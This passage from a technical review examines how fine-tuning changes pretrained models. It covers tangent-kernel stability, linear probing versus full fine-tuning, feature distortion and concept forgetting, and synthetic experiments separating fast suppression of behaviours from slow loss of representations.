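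Wang and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, using 100 financial texts and four models. The similarity was lower than with LoRA in most cases but never fell below 0.985. In three runs of 50 passes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it ended between 0.998 and 0.999. Training diverged at ten times the highest learning rate used in those runs. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing directions and does not learn entirely new ones.

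Adding 9,000 examples selected by Wang and colleagues' method to 1,000 from the target field raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the 1,000 alone. This is only weak evidence that the kernel stayed fixed, because the method first narrows the candidates by comparing hidden states. On four tasks for which the paper reports this step separately, it accounts for about 80% of the gain over training on the target field alone. A kernel could also be useful for ranking examples even if it changed considerably during training.

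For a language model, the full tangent kernel between two inputs is a table with an entry for every pair of output words. Wang and colleagues reduce this table to a single number. Their selection method simplifies it further by using the gradient of the sum of all outputs. This version ranks pairs of inputs much as the standard single-number kernel does, with a rank correlation above 0.95. But neither version can show whether fine-tuning changed how the model learns to choose between two particular words, such as "yes" and "no".

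### What a high cosine similarity can hide

Suppose fine-tuning changes the kernel on two inputs as follows:

K₀ = [[10, 9], [9, 10]]

K₁ = [[11, 8], [8, 11]]

Their cosine similarity is 364/√(362 × 370), or 0.995, so the kernel is stable by the usual standard. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the kernel matrix on the training examples directly controls how the training error decays. With squared error and very small steps, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue.

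Both matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The eigenvalue for (1, 1), which moves the two outputs in the same direction, is 19 in both matrices. The eigenvalue for (1, −1), which moves them in opposite directions, rises from 1 to 3, so the network learns to tell the inputs apart three times as fast. If both outputs start at 0 and the targets are 1 and −1, one unit of training time leaves 37% of the error under the first kernel and 5% under the second.

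Cosine similarity barely reflects this because it depends on the squares of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of 19 contributes 361 to the squared length of the first matrix, and the eigenvalue of 1 contributes 1. But a classifier must give different outputs to different inputs, and the small eigenvalue governs how those outputs differ.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the cosine similarity is at least 1 − ε, training behaves as it would with the starting kernel, apart from a change of speed and an error term. Their bound on that error is proportional to the length of the whole kernel matrix:

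η × ‖K₀‖ × √(2ε)/(1 − ε) × ‖γ‖

where η is the learning rate and γ lists the slopes of the loss. In the two-input example, the kernel-dependent part of this bound is about 2, while the starting kernel's own effect along (1, −1) is 1. The error can therefore be twice as large as the effect it is supposed to be a small correction to. Even a similarity of 0.999 would allow an error of about 0.85 in that direction.

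The problem can also arise with more inputs. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured how concentrated the kernels of individual token positions are in three language models. They divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one and found values between 1.5 and 5.2, so a few directions dominate. A kernel on 100 inputs with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5 has a ratio of 1.5. If all 99 small eigenvalues triple, the cosine similarity with the original kernel is still 0.995. With a ratio of 5.2 and equally sized small eigenvalues, the same change would cause a noticeable drop, to 0.88.

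The kernels in these experiments may not have changed in this way, and a similarity of 0.999 does show that the dominant directions hardly moved. A researcher could check the other directions by taking each eigenvector u of the starting kernel, scaled to length 1, and comparing uᵀK₀u with uᵀKₜu. In the example, these values are 19 and 19 for one direction and 1 and 3 for the other. This check needs only the matrices already computed.

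### Weight drift and hidden states in Llama-3-8B

Kowsher and Chen tested laziness in Llama-3-8B because their training method relies on it. To save memory, the method runs the whole text through the model but computes gradients at only some token positions. They fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and measured how far the weights moved. In every group of weights, the average change was below 1.1% of the original size, even when they computed gradients at all positions.

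Small weight drift is only indirect evidence that features stay fixed. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns that preserves the length of every vector has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 64, so a 1% change has size 0.64. If fine-tuning puts that whole change into one direction, the matrix can stretch that direction by 64%. A feature that relies on that direction would change a great deal, even though the matrix as a whole changed by only 1%.

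Kowsher and Chen therefore also compared kernels before and after fine-tuning. They built these kernels from the model's hidden states at four layers and five token positions, so the comparison tests activation features, not gradients. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.955 to 0.990 on BoolQ and from 0.92 to 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Nearly all the change happened in the first of four passes through the data. They conclude that how much the kernel changes depends on the task, and they don't claim that training is exactly lazy.

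Even an agreement of 0.94, roughly the median on ARC-Challenge, could reflect a substantial change. Hidden states for different texts tend to point in similar directions, which adds a large shared component to the kernel. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between final-layer vectors for different texts in Pythia-2.8B, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If Llama's hidden states are similarly aligned, much of the measured agreement comes from this shared component.

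The runs behind these comparisons also trained through only 100 token positions, which seems to disturb the model less than full fine-tuning does. On ARC-Challenge, the restricted method raised accuracy from 44% to 76% and lowered scores on four other benchmarks by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 6.6 points for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may well change the hidden states more too.

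### Long runs, reinforcement learning and unrelated inputs

A kernel that has stopped changing late in training may still differ from the one at the start. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten inputs over 800 passes through the data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and appeared nearly constant from about pass 219 onward. This is evidence about transformer training in general, not fine-tuning specifically, but the pattern resembles what Kowsher and Chen saw in hidden states. If fine-tuning often follows it, a kernel computed after the first pass could predict the rest of the run better than one computed at the pretrained weights.

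Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty because the model generates its own training examples, so the data change as the model does. Tomihari analyzed it with the tangent kernel at the current weights, which describes each small step even if the kernel changes during training. The analysis splits the kernel into two parts. One comes from training the output layer and depends on the inner products of the final hidden states. The other comes from training the rest of the network and depends on the output weights. In the two-weight network v·w·x at x = 1, these parts are w² and v².

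In experiments on Pythia-2.8B, the output layer completed its change faster than any other part of the model. Tomihari argues that this is useful because it quickly reshapes the second part of the kernel. Training the output layer alone before training the whole model increased reward more in the first pass of full training. If Tomihari is right, a changing kernel helps the model learn. But the experiment doesn't show how much the kernel changed, and a large change in one part could barely affect the total. In the earlier two-weight example with w = 10, v rose from 0.1 to 0.3, so v² grew ninefold while the whole kernel grew by less than 0.2%.

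For a developer worried about side effects, the choice of inputs on which to measure the kernel may matter more than the length of training. Malladi and colleagues compared kernels on each task's own test examples, and the full fine-tuning runs of Wang and colleagues used texts from a single field. In the earlier example of customer-service transcripts and refusals, the kernel values between the transcripts and dangerous requests could change while the kernel among the transcripts stays almost the same. Measuring those values before and after fine-tuning, along with the change in refusals, would test whether a fixed kernel can predict that change, as it is supposed to.

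## Experiments comparing a frozen model body with full fine-tuning

Kernel measurements show how far a model's features moved during fine-tuning, but not whether the movement helped. To find out, researchers train the same pretrained model on the same data in three ways:

- Linear probing freezes the model's body, meaning every layer below the output layer, and trains only a new linear output layer on the last hidden activations.
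- Full fine-tuning trains the body and the new output layer together.
- Probing followed by fine-tuning fits the output layer with the body frozen, then trains everything.

The accuracy gap between probing and full fine-tuning measures only roughly how much changing the activations helped or hurt, because the two methods can also fit the output layer differently.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

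The best-known version of this experiment is in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on new images from the same source and on ten sets of images from shifted distributions. In Living-17, for example, a model learns the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, then has to recognize brown bears and polar bears. In FMoW, it learns to classify satellite images of North America and is tested on images of Africa and Europe.

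The table shows some of their accuracies, in percent. "Both" means probing followed by fine-tuning.

| Training data → shifted data | Same source: probing | Fine-tuning | Both | Shifted: probing | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches → photos, clip art, paintings | 89.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Living-17: some animal types → others | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
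| FMoW: North America → Africa, Europe | 49.1 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a different image collection | 91.8 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 91.8 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Average over all datasets | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |

On average, fine-tuning beat probing by 2 points on familiar data and lost to it by 7 points on shifted data. Three of the ten shifts, where probing won by 18 to 24 points, raised the second average, and the median gap was 4.5 points. Fine-tuning won on the two shifted datasets designed to replicate the original closely.

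Ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and probing averaged 67.1%.

### How the features and the output layer stop matching

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. Suppose the network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. The correct output is 3x₁ + 3x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), with target 3. Probing raises v to 3, which also gives the right answer on the unseen input (0, 1).

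Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. With very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 1.59 and b₁ ≈ 1.88, whose product is 3. But b₂ stays at 1, because the training input is zero in the second coordinate. The network outputs 1.59 on (0, 1) instead of 3 because fine-tuning fitted v to the training input's enlarged activation, while the activation for (0, 1) did not grow.

With more features, the network is f(x) = v · Bx, where B is a matrix. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the features of any input x by

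ΔB x = −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ (xᵢ · x) v

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and ℓ′ᵢ is again the slope of the loss on example i. If x is perpendicular to every training input, its features do not change at all. The output layer changes for every input, however, so it no longer suits the features that stayed where they were.

Stopping early doesn't solve the problem in this model. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the pretrained features are good enough and the output layer starts at random, the error on shifted data stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning. The output layer would have to get close to its ideal value to be accurate on inputs outside the training span, but moving it that far would change the features inside the span enough to cause errors on inputs there. Probing has no error on shifted data if the pretrained features are perfect. If they are slightly wrong, fine-tuning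 does better on familiar data because it can correct them.

Features change less when fine-tuning starts from a fitted output layer, because little error is left to drive the change. In the one-feature network, if v starts at 3, the training error is zero and no parameters change. If v starts at 2.9, b₁ rises only to 1.03, and the output on (0, 1) is 2.91.

This protection depends on the fitted output layer being nearly right. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, described earlier, probing first only delayed the distortion. Probing had fitted the output weights without the missing feature, so fine-tuning had to change them again.

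Kumar and colleagues also measured feature changes in a real network. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the shifted images' features still moved 89% as far, whereas under the linear argument, features outside the training span should not move. The evidence is much clearer that training a linear probe before fine-tuning reduces feature changes, as this cut the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

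The linear theorem is also hard to apply literally to ImageNet, the largest dataset. ImageNet has over a million training images, and a 224-by-224-pixel image contains about 150,000 numbers, so the training images could span every input direction. Yet some of the largest losses from fine-tuning occurred on shifted versions of ImageNet. The mismatch between features and output layer may still be the cause, but in a deep network the mismatch cannot depend only on which input directions the training data cover.

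### The size of the output layer

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found another reason why features change less when linear probing comes before fine-tuning. Probing makes the output weights much larger, so a small change in the activations has a large effect on the output.

For a classifier with output Vφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the last hidden activation vector, the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning is

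K(x, xᵢ) = (φ(x) · φ(xᵢ) + 1) I + V J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, with one row per class, and J(x) lists how fast each activation changes with each weight in the body. The first term comes from updating the output layer and the second from updating the body, as in Tomihari's later analysis of reinforcement learning.

If V doubles, the body's term quadruples, but one gradient step with the same errors moves the activations only twice as far. When the body's term dominates, about half as much activation movement therefore produces the same change in output.

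Tomihari and Sato found that in RoBERTa-base, probing raised the norm of the output weights from 0.78 to 31 on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning without probing left the norm at 0.78. Their measure of feature change was 21.6 after full fine-tuning and 4.7 after probing followed by fine-tuning. On CB, a smaller language task, probing first reduced this measure only from 22.1 to 12.0, so it did not keep the features nearly fixed.

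They also directly changed the size of the output weights before fine-tuning. Larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes, with or without probing first. Probing still gave smaller changes when the weights were of comparable size, so its benefit comes from both larger weights and a better initial fit.

Larger output weights can make a classifier overconfident, which worsens its calibration, the match between its predicted probabilities and how often it is right. On RTE, probing first barely changed the average calibration error, from 21.2% to 21.7%, but with LoRA it raised the error from 11.9% to 18.1%. Temperature scaling, which divides all outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, brought the error to between 5% and 6.2% in all four cases.

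### Changing activations inside a fixed-kernel theory

A theory that holds a network's tangent features fixed can still be used to study changes in its activations, because with a large output layer the activations can change while the tangent features stay fixed.

The two-weight network v·w·x now starts with w = 1 and v = 10, and a constant 9 is subtracted from its output. Training raises the output at x = 1 from 1 to 3, which moves the weights to w ≈ 1.197 and v ≈ 10.02. The hidden activation grows by 20%, but the tangent kernel, w² + v², rises by less than 1%, from 101 to 101.9. The linear model at the starting weights predicts an output of 2.996, so it is almost exact even though the activation changed.

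The theory therefore works if the activation changes substantially affect the output but are small enough to leave the kernel nearly unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning in Tomihari and Sato's experiments does not seem to meet this condition. On CB, the average cosine similarity between the features of different inputs fell from 0.997 to 0.34, so their inner products, which make up the output layer's part of the kernel, must have changed considerably relative to one another. At the start of training, the body's part accounted for only about 20% of the predicted change in output, so the output layer's part mattered more.

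When probing came before fine-tuning, the similarity on CB fell only to 0.80 and the body's part accounted for nearly all of the predicted change, so the approximation is more plausible in that case. But Tomihari and Sato derived their formulas for a single pass through the data under a fixed kernel, and they list both as limitations. The formulas are more useful for explaining why a larger output layer reduces feature change than for predicting how much the features will change in a full run.

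### Forgetting unrelated concepts

A model can do worse on shifted data because its output layer no longer fits, even if its activations still contain the relevant information. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning loses this information. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, on one dataset. For other datasets, they fitted new linear output layers, called linear probes, to CLIP's activations from before and after fine-tuning. They call a fall in probe accuracy "concept forgetting".

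The table gives the average change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points. Both penalty methods also fitted the output layer first.

| Fine-tuned on | Full fine-tuning | Probing first | Weight penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −8.8 | −6.0 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
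| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

A random output layer cannot have caused this forgetting, because Mukhoti and colleagues started the output layer in the full fine-tuning runs from CLIP's encodings of the class names. Training the output layer alone before full fine-tuning reduced the loss in every row, but much of it usually remained. Learning house numbers does little to preserve the features that distinguish types of landscape, however well the output layer fits at the start.

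The weight penalty is the same idea as the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights discussed earlier. The feature penalty, which Mukhoti and colleagues call LDIFS, instead adds to the loss

λ × (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ; θ) − Φ(xᵢ; θ₀)‖²

where Φ joins activations from several layers into one vector and the sum runs over the N fine-tuning inputs. Penalizing only the last layer was not effective. The feature penalty let the weights move further than the weight penalty did, but it kept the activations closer to their original values and generally reduced forgetting more. It also cost less accuracy on the new task. On traffic signs, accuracy was 98.5% with full fine-tuning, 97.8% with the feature penalty and 95.0% with the weight penalty.

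When the researchers applied the penalty only to satellite images, activations on everyday photographs and traffic signs also stayed close to their original values. This is encouraging for developers who no longer have the pretraining data, though it may not hold for inputs that activate very different parts of a model.

LDIFS is designed to preserve coordinates, so it would penalize even a harmless rotation. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) is instead designed to preserve which inputs have similar features. For language models trained to score the quality of responses, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the original text-generating output layer and continues to train it alongside the new scoring layer. The hidden activations can then change, as long as they remain useful for producing text.

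### Evidence from newer and larger models

Larger models still forget when fine-tuned, but less than smaller ones do. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on ImageNet, performance on other tasks fell by an average of 2.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 2.3 for the larger ViT-L/14. For DINOv2, which was pretrained on images alone, the drop was 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger.

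In robot control, developers often attach a new action module to a model pretrained on images and text, which creates the same risk as a random output layer. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that plain training caused a significant loss of pretrained knowledge, and that blocking the new module's gradients from reaching the body greatly reduced this loss. The body still learned the task because it also trained on the robot's actions written as discrete tokens.

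*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning on narrow robot data can also degrade pretrained abilities, whichever gradients the developer blocks. It adds that the earlier work never tested blocking without the action tokens, so it is uncertain how much protection the blocking itself provides. Freezing the whole body avoids this degradation, but according to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), it reduces performance on the robot's task.

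The effect also depends on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared probing with full fine-tuning on recordings of brain activity. Fine-tuning did worse than probing in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, and its average change over all 24 was a loss of 5.1 points. CBraMod improved in 19 of 25 conditions and gained 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion from random output layers, but it did not test probing followed by fine-tuning, which would have helped to check that explanation.

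Fine-tuning can even make a model more robust. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), fine-tuning on blood-cell images from one scanner raised the score on that scanner from 0.50 to 0.78, and on a scanner absent from the fine-tuning data from 0.61 to 0.76. The model also learned more about the task, so the gain cannot be attributed to better features alone. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned tissue-image models with an objective designed to reduce the influence of stains and scanners on their features, and robustness improved in every model tested. Changing the features is therefore not harmful in itself, and the outcome depends on the training objective.

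### What probe accuracy predicts

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that probes can predict the results of full fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze take relations that language models have already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and give each answer an arbitrary new label. If "Europe" becomes "crab", they fine-tune the model to answer "crab" for Paris, then test whether it also answers "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

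The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, and fine-tuning updated every weight. Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations. Across relations, probe accuracy correlated with accuracy on the held-out cases at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The model's accuracy at stating the original facts correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. With controls for that accuracy, relation size and how often the relation's subjects appear in pretraining text, the probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

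The probe also helped to predict individual mistakes. Its three highest-ranked answers included 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. Full fine-tuning seems to build on structure that was already linearly readable, even though it can change every activation. But the probe did not predict most errors, and the researchers did not measure how much the activations changed.

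Every model reached 100% on its fine-tuning examples, so probe accuracy did not predict how well the models would fit their training data. High probe accuracy also does not mean that fine-tuning will beat probing on shifted data. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model on Living-17, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted images and probing scored 66%. With the better model in the earlier table, probing gained 16 points and fine-tuning gained 7, which put probing ahead.

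A poor probe result can also come from probing the wrong layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that in vision transformers, probes on intermediate layers perform better than probes on the final ones when the new data differ from the pretraining data. A low score at the last layer may therefore understate how useful the model's pretrained features are for fine-tuning.

Finally, a probe for the new task does not measure how fine-tuning affects other abilities. After fine-tuning on satellite images, the CLIP models trained with and without the feature penalty both scored between 98% and 99% on that task. But when Mukhoti and colleagues refitted probes on other datasets, accuracy had fallen by an average of 5.7 points for the model trained without the penalty and risen by 1.3 points for the model trained with it.

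## Experiments that track known structure through fine-tuning

Nobody has a full list of what a large pretrained model represents, so researchers can probe only for information they think to look for. Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because the researcher writes the rules that generate the training data, and so knows which hidden variables help to predict it and can check each one throughout fine-tuning.

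### A grammar with known hidden symbols

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. In the main experiment, the grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the only ones the model sees. At each level, every symbol has six rules, each replacing it with a different pair. Two symbols at the same level never share a pair, so a researcher can work backwards from the 16 visible symbols to all the hidden ones.

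Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next visible symbol. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The new data contained nothing unfamiliar, and the training did not explicitly penalize using a deleted rule.

They tested what the model does separately from what it represents:

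- For generation, the model writes sequences, and the researchers count how often it uses a deleted rule.
- For representation, they take a sequence that follows the kept rules and replace one pair with a pair from a deleted rule for the same hidden symbol. They then compare the model's final activations on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means the model treats the two pairs as synonyms.
- For prediction, they put deleted rules in the earlier part of a sequence and test whether the model can still predict a last symbol that follows the kept rules.

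They also fitted linear probes for the hidden symbols on sequences with kept rules and tested them on sequences with deleted rules. Like the similarity test, this test compares inputs within one version of the model, so it cannot show whether a frozen probe from the pretrained model would still work after fine-tuning.

### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Before fine-tuning, about half the rules in the sequences the model generated were ones that Luo and colleagues later deleted. During fine-tuning, this share quickly fell to near zero at every level, but the similarity between synonyms stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the model still predicted well when deleted rules appeared in the context, so it could interpret rules that it now rarely used. Much later, the similarity fell and these predictions got worse at about the same time.

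The model stopped using the lowest-level rules first and the highest-level ones last. With k rules kept per symbol, the time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), so with three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. During the slow forgetting, by contrast, representations at the three levels tested began to fail at similar times, although the model had learned them one after another in pretraining.

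Luo and colleagues suggest that large language models are often between the two stages, which would explain why researchers can sometimes bring back suppressed capabilities with a different prompt. Their prompting test supports only part of this. They gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, which included the deleted rules. The model usually identified the hidden symbol behind that half correctly, but it wrote the second half almost entirely with the kept rules.

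### Why the two speeds differ

For the fast stage, Luo and colleagues propose a linear model on fixed features. Suppose pretraining has given each hidden symbol h its own feature vector, at right angles to the others, and fine-tuning trains only a linear output layer. The first gradient step then changes the score of each possible next symbol y in proportion to

p_new(y | h) − p_old(y | h)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of y under the original and restricted grammars. At the lowest level, a visible symbol has about six possible partners, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, three of them have probability 1/3 and the others have none, so each probability changes by 1/6. At higher levels, the prediction passes through several rules, and the changes partly average out. Their typical size, for a grammar with v symbols and m original rules per symbol, is

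√((1/k^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ) / v)

When k is much smaller than m, this is roughly proportional to 1/k^(ℓ/2). If halving the signal doubles the time it takes to change the output, the suppression times should grow as k^(ℓ/2), as they did. The match is only approximate, because with half the rules kept, the full formula predicts that the top level takes 3.8 times as long as the bottom one, not five.

A more direct test was to train the transformer's linear approximation at the pretrained weights instead of the transformer itself. The linear approximation began to suppress the lowest-level rules at the same time as the transformer, but was slower at every higher level. The transformer's tangent features must therefore have changed in ways that sped up learning, even while it still treated deleted and kept synonyms alike. Fixed-feature theory explains the start of the fast stage, but not all of it.

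Luo and colleagues attribute the slow stage, by contrast, to random differences between training batches, which gradually push the weights away from their pretrained values. They argue that the average gradient neither protects nor damages the representations of deleted rules. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, so t steps in the same direction move it by about ηt. If the steps have random signs, they mostly cancel and move it by only about η√t. With η = 0.0001, 10,000 steps move a weight by about 1 if their direction is consistent and about 0.01 if it is random.

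The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is proportional to 1/η if the steps point in a consistent direction and to 1/η² if they are random, where η is the learning rate. If consistent steps drive suppression and random steps drive representational forgetting, tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and forgetting nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues found this pattern across three learning rates. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as expected from random steps. On this account, suppressing a behavior at one-tenth the learning rate takes ten times as many steps, but the accumulated noise at that point is about 3.2 times smaller.

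In another experiment, they stopped the loss from further lowering the probability of any symbol that was already sufficiently unlikely. Use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but representational forgetting followed the same course as before. This is good evidence that continued suppression did not cause the forgetting.

Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values counteracts the drift, and a strong enough pull kept the probes accurate on deleted rules for the whole run. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, and so away from their pretrained values. This takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, or 100,000 steps with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Weight decay makes the model forget sooner if this is less time than the noise alone would take. Neither method changed how quickly the model stopped using deleted rules,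 so testing only its outputs could not show which one the developer had used.

### From the grammar to natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-weight model pretrained on passages that switched randomly between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from the model's writing well before step 100. To test whether the model still represented French, they compared its activations on coherent French sentences with those on the same sentences in scrambled order. The two sets of activations became much more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to represent the meaning of French text.

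Relearning showed the same change. Training the step-100 model on both languages restored its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, restoring it took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had seen only English. Experiments with English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French, gave similar results.

The bilingual model makes it more plausible that the two stages occur in real language models, but the gap between them was much shorter than in the grammar. Step 100 corresponds to only about 3.3 million tokens of fine-tuning data, so an ordinary run could easily reach the second stage. The cause of the forgetting is also less certain. Weight decay cannot explain it, because the results were similar without weight decay. But Luo and colleagues did not test whether noise was responsible by varying the learning rate in this model, and consistent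 updates from the English data could also have damaged the French representations.

They also fine-tuned two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation only "in limited cases". This weakens the case for applying the result to current systems, which are far larger and go through several kinds of training. All these experiments also narrowed the training data without requiring the model to learn anything new, which makes old representations more likely to persist.

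### Thin changes over old capabilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. In their account, fine-tuning usually adds a small change, which they call a "wrapper", on top of capabilities that remain intact. They tested this on transformers whose abilities they knew. They built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into model weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

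In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count chosen letters in a string, usually the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. If it did this, removing the step that adds one should restore its count of a.

They found this when b had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate was low. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a and made it worse at counting b. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. But the experiment's design favored the wrapper explanation, because the researchers had constructed the data so that the model could use its old capability as a shortcut. With a learning rate ten times higher, the probes became less accurate when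 b had been rare in pretraining. Later results from Luo and colleagues also suggest that a higher learning rate would do more damage.

Jain and colleagues also measured how quickly a fine-tuned model regained its old ability when trained on the old task again, a test they call reverse fine-tuning. The model could count a again after 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included many examples of counting b, and after about 3,000 steps if such examples had been rare. A comparison model that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate.

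They then tried to remove plot twists from small models that write children's stories. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. The share was also 12% in a comparison model pretrained without any twists, so this figure probably reflects errors by the automatic classifier that judged the stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56% in the first model and 31% in the comparison model. After 3,000 steps, it was 75% and 81%. The first model had therefore kept something that helped it relearn twists quickly, although this was not visible in its outputs before retraining.

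Slow relearning does not prove that fine-tuning has erased a representation. The longer Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their model, the more steps it needed to relearn the full grammar, even while their probes could still read the hidden symbols almost perfectly. Some of the extra steps went into undoing the suppression. The model even took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than an untrained model took to learn them.

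### The same circuit in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for preserved structure in a real language model. The task was to read what each of seven boxes held, then name the object in a given box. They compared Llama-7B with three versions of it that developers or the researchers had fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic.

They first identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that Llama-7B relies on for this task. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another. The heads in this circuit find the position of the right object and then fetch the object from that position. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

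| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero, so the original heads still performed the task after fine-tuning, and performed it better in the arithmetic models. But these heads accounted for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points those models gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched each arithmetic model for its own circuit, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones. The added heads performed the same functions as the old ones.

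They also copied the outputs of selected heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. The original model could therefore use the fine-tuned model's activations directly, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had rotated them. This is stronger evidence for unchanged coordinates than Luo and colleagues' similarity test on grammar, but it covers only the activations that matter for one task.

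### When fine-tuning builds new structure

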